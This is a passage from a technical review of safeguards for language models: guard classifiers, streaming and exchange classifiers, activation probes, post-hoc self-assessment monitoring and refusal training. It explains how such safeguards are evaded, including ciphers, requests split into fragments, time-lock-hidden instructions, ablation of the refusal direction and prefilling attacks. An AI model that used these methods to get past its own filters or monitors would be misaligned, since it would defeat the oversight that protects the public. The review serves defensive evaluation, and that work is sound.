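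Training a model on this kind of rewording works, at least when the model is tested on the same kind. Zhao and colleagues trained BabelGuard-7B on a separate portion of their data and also gave it the rule. After rewording, its recall fell only from 99% to 97%, but its false refusals rose from 6% to 19%.

Young found a similar result with a different method, testing ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones, many framed as research or business questions. Qwen3Guard 8B did best overall, with an accuracy of 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Since 135 of the new prompts were harmful, its recall on them was between 29% and 36%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, 6.5 points, but it was one of two models that sometimes answered the harmful request. Young suspects that the guard models had seen the public prompts in training.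 That is plausible, but the study can't rule out that the new prompts were simply harder.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested whether guard models change their verdicts when a response, rather than a request, is reworded without changing its meaning. Of the responses that six open guard models confidently called unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that reversed the verdict, compared with fewer than 1% of those confidently called safe. The errors therefore mostly help attackers, although the rate depends on how many paraphrases one tries, and some of the unsafe groups may have been small.

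The researchers then trained the models to give all paraphrases of a text a similar score. This cut the variation in scores by about 58%, and accuracy on a standard benchmark rose slightly on average. The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. On those styles, the rate at which the larger Granite Guardian reversed a confident "safe" verdict rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

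### Other languages

Translation appears to weaken current classifiers less than professional rewording does, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that five small general-purpose guard models, used to check AI agents, lost an average of 0.7 points of recall in widely used languages, 1.2 points in a middle group and 0.9 points in languages with little training data. Two larger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, lost no recall in any group.

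The averages combine two opposite errors. Nemotron Nano 9B missed more harmful requests, and its loss grew from 3.8 points in the first group to 5.5 in the last. Two smaller models instead began to block more requests in Swahili and Amharic, which protects recall but also blocks more harmless requests from people who speak those languages.

Astroware ran into the second error while building HaloGuard. An early version was trained on translated harmful prompts but no translated harmless ones, and it flagged the Chinese translation of "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Astroware then translated both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair into 46 languages. Quality control was weaker for languages with little data. In a trial with Amharic, the automatic check on whether translations kept their harmful meaning rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks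 had found accurate, so Astroware turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

Results are less favourable on tests written by native speakers. Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems, from a keyword list to two current guard models, on public content-moderation test sets in eleven languages. The systems had to tell harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. The test sets contain hateful posts and similar messages rather than requests to an assistant, so the figures don't carry over directly.

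Sabadin and colleagues found that when false refusal rates are reported without recall, the language a system handles worst can appear to be the most fairly treated. A classifier that performs poorly in a language flags very little in it, so its false refusal rate is low. This finding applies to any operator who relies on false refusal rates.

### Requests buried in other text

An input classifier may also have to find a short harmful request in a lot of innocent text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) reports that adding retrieved documents to the prompt changed between 3% and 24% of input verdicts, depending on the guard model, even though nobody was attacking the classifier. Most of the changes were from right to wrong, and Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often.

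Long requests cause a further problem because a small classifier can read only a limited window of text at once. If the software cuts off the rest, the classifier can miss a harmful request there. *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes splitting the text into overlapping windows and blocking it if any window looks unsafe. A text of 10,000 tokens then takes about four passes. Checking more windows also increases false refusals. At a rate of 4.3% per window, and if errors were independent, four windows would wrongly flag about 16% of safe texts. A harmful request would still pass if its pieces looked harmless in every window.

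The same limit applies to encodings. Astroware trained HaloGuard on common ones, such as base64, but did not try to teach it to decode arbitrary ciphers. If the main model can decode a cipher that the classifier can't, a harmful request written in that cipher may get past the classifier.

### Harmful tasks in permitted parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from the fact that complex things consist of simpler ones. Write a forbidden result w as a structure S that combines parts e₁ to eₙ:

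- w = S(e₁, e₂, ..., eₙ).

Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but many of its individual functions also occur in ordinary software. If each part is permitted, someone can request the parts in separate conversations and combine them. The classifier sees one part at a time and judges each correctly. An output classifier has the same problem, since each response is also harmless when read alone.

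The argument that an attacker can assemble a prohibited answer from permitted parts holds only if the attacker already knows the answer's structure and which parts to request, the parts are useful yet permitted, and nobody connects the conversations. Often one of these conditions fails. In the extreme case, any text can be built from permitted letters, but a person who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the text. Providers can also review an account's requests together, and Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend user monitoring and access controls.

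Their formal theorem concerns output filters, and it needs two assumptions. The model must be able to apply any reversible code that the user describes. The policy must also treat an encoded text as forbidden whenever the plain text is forbidden and the reader can decode it. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the policy permits some responses and forbids others. Take one of each.
2. Some reversible code turns the forbidden response into the permitted one.
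3. The user may know that code, so the permitted response may be the forbidden one in disguise.
4. A filter that sees only the response can't rule this out, so it has to forbid the permitted response as well.
5. The same holds for every permitted response. The filter must therefore forbid everything or permit everything.

This theorem doesn't apply to an input classifier, because the user has to describe the code in the request. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the strict result doesn't cover systems that judge request and response together, as an exchange classifier does. They offer a separate argument about requests that contain programs. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property. That holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory. On real machines, checking what a program does is very hard rather than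 impossible, and antivirus software faces the same difficulty.

### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

The second paper does address input classifiers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that, for some models, harmful prompts exist that no sufficiently fast filter can tell from innocent ones. Their construction depends on a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but takes a known, long time to solve. In the version they use, the solution is

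- r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two large primes.

Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut. Anyone else must square r, then square the result, and so on t times, and extra processors don't help. The argument has four steps:

1. People can phrase innocent prompts in very many ways, so the choice of words is partly random and can carry hidden information.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution of a time-lock puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted text together look like random digits.
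3. The attacker generates an innocent-looking prompt and lets those digits make the random choices of wording. To any fast observer, such prompts are statistically the same as innocent ones.
4. The model recovers the digits from the wording, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that can't spend that much time has nothing to detect.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to its internals. Most importantly, the model must carry out the fourth step. The theorem proves that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary models behave this way, and the researchers concede that their model may be contrived. In two variants, one where the model shares a secret key with the attacker and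 one where it publishes a public key, even filters more powerful than the model fail.

Ball and colleagues prove an impossibility result for output filters that holds even when the filter also sees the prompt and has more computing time than the model. For this result they assume that harm is hard to recognise, because the harmfulness of an answer depends on a hidden message that no efficient filter can uncover. They note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem may apply to a business plan whose bad effects appear only later, but it has little relevance to a plain recipe for a nerve agent.

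Ball and colleagues defend the use of contrived examples by pointing to cryptography, where flaws that once looked artificial have led to real thefts. One, in a type of program that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, cost its users more than $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but not a reason to do without one. Both papers concern guarantees against every possible attacker, while an operator wants to know how many actual requests a classifier stops and what its drawbacks are. A filter that catches 90% of plainly worded harmful requests still catches them even if some cleverly built prompt can defeat it.

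The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model holds in most real deployments. Input classifiers are kept small to save compute, and a small classifier will miss some disguised requests that the main model understands. A provider can narrow the gap by sending doubtful requests to a larger classifier, which uses more compute per request. It can also use a probe on the main model's activations. Neither paper's theorems on filters cover such probes, but Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee their reliability either.

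## Screening the response while it is being written

When a disguised request gets past a small input classifier, the model's answer is often plainer than the request. A question that an attacker has scattered through a long document may lead to instructions in ordinary English, which an output or exchange classifier can recognise. The service can hold back the answer until the model has finished, which keeps the user waiting, or send the text as the model writes it, in which case the classifier has to judge an incomplete answer.

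### Scoring an unfinished answer

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) calls these two approaches full detection and partial detection. Protect AI and Guardrails AI, two suppliers of guard software, did partial detection by running a classifier trained on complete texts on whatever the model had written so far. Its scores may be unreliable on unfinished text, so the paper proposes training on unfinished text instead. The paper's dataset has 29,000 request-response pairs with labels on individual tokens, and its monitor classifies the response after each new token.

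A streaming classifier works in a loop. The model produces a token, the classifier updates its score, and the service compares the score with the threshold. Below the threshold, the user gets the token; above it, the answer ends. The service can't reverse a decision to stop, so the highest score decides the outcome:

- Block the answer if the maximum of p₁, p₂, ..., p_T exceeds the threshold, where p_t is the score after t tokens.

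Checking a response at every token makes false refusals harder to avoid than checking it once. In a 1,000-token answer, the classifier's score has 1,000 chances to cross the threshold by mistake, although far fewer of these are independent because neighbouring scores are so similar. One remedy is to ignore brief spikes. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which presents a streaming classifier called StreamGuard, uses a "debounced" rule that counts a response as unsafe only if the signal persists.

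Developers also have to decide what the classifier should learn to predict from the opening of an answer, because training labels usually describe a whole text. An answer that ends in a weapon recipe and a textbook answer may begin with the same two paragraphs of harmless chemistry. If both are equally common in the training data, a classifier that must predict the final label from the opening does best by giving a 50% probability of harm each time. That is a reasonable forecast but a poor basis for blocking. A threshold below 50% stops the textbook answer too, and one above 50% lets both answers run until they diverge.

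Anthropic's first system of this kind relied on forecasts. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to estimate, after every token, the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. Training minimised

- Loss = λ × (next-token loss) + the sum over t of BCE(y, p_t).

Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −ln(p_t) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The next-token term continues to train the model to predict text, which prevents it from specialising too narrowly, and λ sets the term's weight.

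At the start of training, p_t was the score at token t. Over the first three quarters of training, the researchers gradually replaced this score with the highest score so far, which matches how the service uses the classifier. Using the highest score from the beginning can make training unstable, because the model then learns only from the top-scoring token in each answer.

Even a classifier that reads the complete answer makes many mistakes. *Predict, Don't React* lists published results for four open guard models of this kind on six sets of responses. Their average F1, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 62.3 for Google's ShieldGemma to 81.4 for WildGuard.

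### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The "constitution" in the name is a plain-language list of rules describing forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as the properties of household ones. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each rule. Software then translated and paraphrased them and wrapped some in known jailbreaks, and another model invented new attacks. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku on this material to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one as an input classifier and one as a streaming output classifier.

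Anthropic then ran 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons against the model with and without the classifiers. Without them, 86% succeeded, so the model's own refusals had stopped only 14%. With them, 4.4% succeeded. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers because many of the prompts used methods developed specifically to defeat trained refusal, while attacks on this kind of classifier were still new, although the set included some. The test was also static, so attackers could not adapt their prompts to the classifiers.

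The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it reflects a difference of 19 conversations. The increase wasn't statistically significant, and the true increase could be near zero or clearly larger than 0.38 points. Sharma and colleagues also found a more noticeable increase on questions about chemistry, which an average over all traffic would hide.

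A separate test gives some idea of what each part contributed. The researchers took a sample of prompts that human attackers had written and ran them against successively stronger set-ups:

| Set-up | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with trained refusal | about 14% |
| Trained refusal and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusal, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

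Success is low even in the first row, probably because many attackers had rewritten the questions until the answers no longer contained much that was useful. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the remaining successful attacks, but it came last, so the test doesn't show how much it would have stopped without the input classifier.

The human attackers tested an earlier prototype, not the system with the 0.38-point rise in refusals. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. No single jailbreak obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for any operator to accept.

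Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025 is a better guide to a usable version. Participants tried to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and the 339 people who succeeded on at least one spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. No one obtained all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), these four each spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

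The demonstration gave attackers two advantages. They could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying it, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of repairing weaknesses. On seven of the eight questions, the answers that passed also contained less information than an unguarded model's. But the attackers may have been able to get more, since most moved on as soon as they had passed.

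### When request and response each look harmless

Ciphers and harmless substitutes for key words were among the methods that worked in the demonstration. Like the "food flavorings" disguise, both put the key to a code in the request and the coded answer in the response, so if separate classifiers check the request and the response, neither has the key and the answer together.

Sharma and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They trained the input classifier to block requests that tried to set up a code or to make the output unintelligible to anyone who hadn't seen the input. This defence depended on recognising the code in the request, and attackers got around it by breaking the request into fragments, so that it no longer looked like a code either.

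The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues removes this dependence because it reads the prompt and response together. It also helps with questions split into fragments, because a reassembled question often resembles the ciphers that input classifiers already learn to block. It still can't detect harm that an attacker spreads over several conversations or hides in a cipher it can't decode.

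Disguises also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of these attacks to Claude Opus 4 on a test of advanced science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The gap between the two results suggests that a patient attacker could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older system because it ran a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 on the whole exchange, whereas the older system used a small model to check the output. Some of the gain in robustness may therefore come from the larger model reading the output rather than from the added context.

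### Two stages instead of one

Most conversations are obviously harmless, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on all of them. A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of traffic that the first passes on, then

- Average cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of that. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together reduced compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used. Because the second stage runs so rarely, the way to save more is to reduce the first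 stage's compute.

A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so the developer can set its threshold low, but anything the first stage misses gets no second check. The cascade's recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the second stage's recall on what it receives, so it can never exceed the first stage's. Bayoumi and colleagues' "risk gate" failed for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues set their first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal collections. A new kind of attack could still get past the first classifier and never reach the better one.

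### A probe as the first stage

A linear probe makes the first stage almost free. For each token t, it computes

- z_t = W · ψ_t + b
- p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)).

ψ_t is the vector of the model's activations at token t, W holds a learned weight for each activation, b is a learned constant, and p_t is the probability that the exchange is harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues use Google's Gemma 3 models to compare the computation required for probes and a separate classifier. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

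A plain probe is jumpy, and a single odd token can push it over the threshold. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training:

- z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + ... + z_{t−15}) / 16.

In live use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight replaced the window, because it requires storing only one number per conversation. The probe performed worse with much longer or much shorter windows.

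Their second change deals with harmless openings. They multiply the training loss at each token by a weight that grows steeply with the score there:

- w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / (the sum of e^(z̄_s/τ) over all tokens s)
- Loss = the sum over t of w_t × BCE(y, probability from z̄_t).

The constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose a harmful exchange has three scored positions, with z̄ equal to −4, −4 and 3. These scores correctly mark the first two positions as harmless and the third as harmful. The unweighted average loss is about 2.7, nearly all of it from the first two positions, because the exchange is labeled "harmful". Training on that average would push the probe to score the harmless opening as harmful. With the weights, the third position receives 99.8% of the total weight and the loss falls to about 0.06, so training puts little pressure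 on the probe to change its scores for the opening.

In a harmless exchange, the same weights instead penalize an isolated high score. If one position scores 3 by mistake, it again receives nearly all the weight, and the loss is about 3. The probe thus learns to avoid isolated false alarms that would cut off a legitimate answer. This method trains the probe to flag harm once there is evidence of it, whereas the first output classifier was trained to predict harm in advance. On probes, it also gave a lower attack success rate than the 2025 method based on the highest score so far.

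The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose material they had not used for training. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when it read every layer, and more when it read fewer. It did better than the smallest external classifier and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either, even though all three refused the same share of everyday chat. The attackers also had not been working against the probe, so the test doesn't measure how well it stops attackers who adapt to it.

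Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier gave the best result, better than combining two external classifiers. The benefit of combining classifiers depends on how much their misses overlap. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attackers' exchanges less similarly than the two external classifiers did.

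This is probably because they work from different material. Two external classifiers both read the text, and their weights are fairly similar, so a disguise that defeats one may well defeat the other. The probe reads the main model's activations, so if that model has decoded a question in order to answer it, the probe may have access to the decoded meaning even when a smaller model couldn't decode the question. This would narrow the gap in ability between a weak filter and a strong model, which limits input screening. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output, but its tests support this only for attackers without access to the weights.

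The production system uses the probe to monitor every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is

- z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

### What the human testing shows

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack all four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The last column gives the rate of these vulnerabilities per million queries, calculated here from the published counts, with a 95% interval. The interval assumes that vulnerabilities are rare, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution.

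| System | Model it guarded | Relative compute | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) |
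| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) |

The efficiency gain is large and well supported. The production system uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. The cascade without a probe refused less than the production system. The rates count every blocked query, including those that should have been blocked, so they slightly overstate false refusals. The production system's rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without acting on it.

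The evidence on robustness is weaker. All four intervals overlap, and the production system's upper limit is higher than the older system's measured rate. Overlap doesn't prove that two systems are equally good, but direct comparisons are also inconclusive. If the production system were as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, it would have at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The same calculation gives about 25% for the exchange classifier against the separate classifiers. For the production system against the cascade it gives about 50%, so the counts provide no real reason to think that the probe made the system more robust.

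Pooling the results strengthens the evidence slightly. The three exchange classifiers, which judge request and response together, had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for separate classifiers. A split at least that favourable would arise by chance about 4% or 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence for exchange classifiers, but it probably overstates the case because the vulnerabilities aren't fully independent. One tester who finds a weakness may develop several attacks from it.

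Conditions, including the guarded model, also changed between campaigns. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of model affected the comparison much, because earlier work had found that the system's robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. That argument is weaker for the probe, which reads the guarded model's own activations.

For the cascade and the production system, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave testers the old questions with their grading criteria. It also stopped limiting queries with a budget of credits. Removing that limit encourages testers to send more queries, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per query even if the system is no stronger. Higher rewards and better information tend to raise that number, and nobody can say which effect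 was larger.

The time testers needed doesn't settle the matter either. Against the separate classifiers, they found four attacks that got all eight questions answered at half detail, which took 27 hours on average by their own account. The only such attack they found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. They needed 33 hours on average to find the cascade's five vulnerabilities, and 30 hours to find the production system's only one.

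Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the cascade, which the table doesn't count. These attackers used automated tools and substantial effort. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but the bounty testers had not found a fully detailed one for the cascade either. A low bounty count reflects what the participants could do for the money on offer, and better-equipped attackers may do more.

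### Faults outside the classifier

One report to the 2025 bounty programme looked at first like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found similar bugs while developing the later systems, and recommend testing the complete service as well as the classifier.

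A classifier also gives no protection when traffic bypasses it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such case. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. Refusal rates and bounty results could not have revealed this gap, because both cover only traffic that the classifiers check.

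### Checks after the answer has gone out

A service can also examine a conversation after the user has the answer. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report notes that such monitoring can outperform live classifiers because it faces fewer limits on time and compute. The usual obstacle is the cost of having a large model reread every conversation.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for Claude, called self-assessment, that avoids most of that computation. After each response, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking the same model to assess the conversation. The model outputs whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether the model refused, along with a one-sentence explanation. Because the service reuses the model's intermediate results from reading the conversation,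 it only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 puts the extra compute at under 2% (*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, 2026).

On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't count harm that both models missed. 凤凰网 adds that the model was trained on example assessments from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have inherited that model's blind spots. Among four models tested, recall rose with size, from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

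Self-assessment happens after the content has reached the user, so it isn't a refusal decision. A service could hold back each answer until the assessment was ready, but this seems to work poorly. According to 凤凰网, blocking on the model's assessment reduced attack success only from 79% to 54%. One reason is that attackers can see a block, unlike a silent flag, and know to rephrase. Another may be that the model assessing the conversation is the same one that the jailbreak just worked on, and the jailbreak text is still in its context.

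A 1% false-positive rate would also be far too high for blocking. It is about twenty times the production classifiers' total refusal rate and would produce about 100,000 false flags in 10 million conversations. For review, the flags become more useful when the provider groups them by account, as Anthropic does daily. If errors were independent, an innocent user with 20 conversations in a day would get five or more flags about once in 700,000 such days, while someone with 20 harmful conversations would get about 16. In practice, errors cluster, and a toxicologist may trigger the same false alarm all day, so a person still has to read the conversations before the provider closes the account.

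凤凰网 reports that this process found that a single business customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and that Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Such detection can end a long campaign partway through, so it suits the weapons projects that Anthropic worries about most, which it expects to require dozens of questions over weeks or months. It protects much less where a single answer is enough.

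## Training the model itself to refuse

A model trained to refuse makes the refusal decision itself, which avoids the gap in ability between a small classifier and the model it guards. The trained model also sees the whole conversation, can give a partial answer and needs no second system. The drawback is that a jailbreak acts on the same computation that makes the refusal decision.

### How a model learns to refuse

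Developers usually begin with examples. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair a harmful request x with a written refusal y, then adjust the weights to make each token of that refusal more probable:

- Loss = −(the sum over t of log p(y_t | x, y₁, ..., y_{t−1})).

They mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals would soon refuse everything.

Preference training comes next. People, or another model, compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices, then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains on the compared pairs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI has also used rule-based rewards, which split a policy into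 clauses and give feedback on each.

Examples and preferences teach a model which requests to refuse, but the model has to infer the rule behind them. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches the written policy directly:

1. Add the relevant policy to a request, with an instruction to consult it before answering.
2. Record the reasoning and the answer that a model then produces.
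3. Have a second model, which also has the policy, discard the unsafe answers.
4. Train the model to produce the recorded reasoning and answer from the request alone, without the policy text.
5. Use reinforcement learning to reward correct decisions to comply or refuse.

The finished model can recall the policy and apply it before it writes the first word that the user sees.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

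Even with a written policy, o3 had to either answer or refuse each request. Yuan and colleagues show how fragile that choice was with two versions of a question about remotely setting off a pyrotechnic charge, both asking for the same technical figures. o3 gave the figures in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

OpenAI's replacement, safe completion, dates from August 2025 and first appeared in GPT-5. The model learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores the answer itself:

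- Reward = h × s.

Here s is safety and h is helpfulness, both scored from 0 to 1, where s = 0 is a severe violation of the policy and s = 1 is no violation. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering something useful instead. A complete answer to a request for weapon instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so it earns 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 earns 0.1, and a refusal that explains the danger and suggests a lawful alternative might earn 0.6.

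Multiplying the scores also means that a mildly unsafe answer can get a higher reward than a safe one. An answer that scores 0.8 for safety and 1 for helpfulness gets 0.8, while the safe alternative gets 0.6. OpenAI's results are consistent with this. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe on malicious requests overall. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably minor.

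Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. Automatic grading showed the largest gain in helpfulness on malicious requests, but this is partly because the grading scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark.

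GPT-5 improved on o3 by a larger margin, scoring 9 percentage points higher in safety on requests of unclear intent and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Of its unsafe answers to biology questions, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in far more than their safety training, so the controlled pair is better evidence for the method. Neither comparison involved attackers who adapted to the model.

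*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more conservative change, in which the model refuses the same requests but explains its refusals more fully. OpenAI still uses safe completion, and the main safety measure in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the share of safe completions, including for requests with images.

### Refusal as a direction in the activations

Researchers have also looked inside models for the refusal decision. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They subtracted one average from the other to get a vector r, the "refusal direction", and then changed the activations x in two ways:

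- Removal: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1.
- Addition: x′ = x + r.

Removing the direction at every layer and token largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Coalson and Hong (2026) repeated the removal on 200 harmful requests in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. The share of harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 92% on Llama-3-8B and from 1.5% to 60% on Gemma-2-9B.

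An attacker needs access to the activations to do this directly, but ordinary jailbreaks appear to have a similar effect without that access. Coalson and Hong measured six kinds of jailbreak, and all of them reduced activity along the refusal direction, by as much as 83%.

Later studies found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work that identified families of directions, any of which can control refusal, and other work that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs were only moderately similar, and a few were almost at right angles.

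Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and both refusal rates approached 100% at high strength. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for more information. An operator therefore can't use these directions to get more correct refusals without more false ones. Removing directions had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

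These models have several directions, but removing one is enough to disable most safety refusals. Coalson and Hong call such a design "fail-open", by analogy with a lock that opens when part of it breaks.

### The first few words of the answer

Another weakness is that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi and colleagues (2025) found. Most refusals in the training data open with one of a few stock phrases. Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but", the rest of the refusal follows easily, so training has little effect on the later tokens. The training data also includes hardly any examples of refusing after an agreeable start.

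A prefilling attack exploits this by writing the start of a compliant response for the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this attack on small open-weight models with requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a three-word opening cut refusals from 100% to 3%.

| Model | Refusals, plain request | Refusals, agreeable opening |
|---|---|---|
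| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% |

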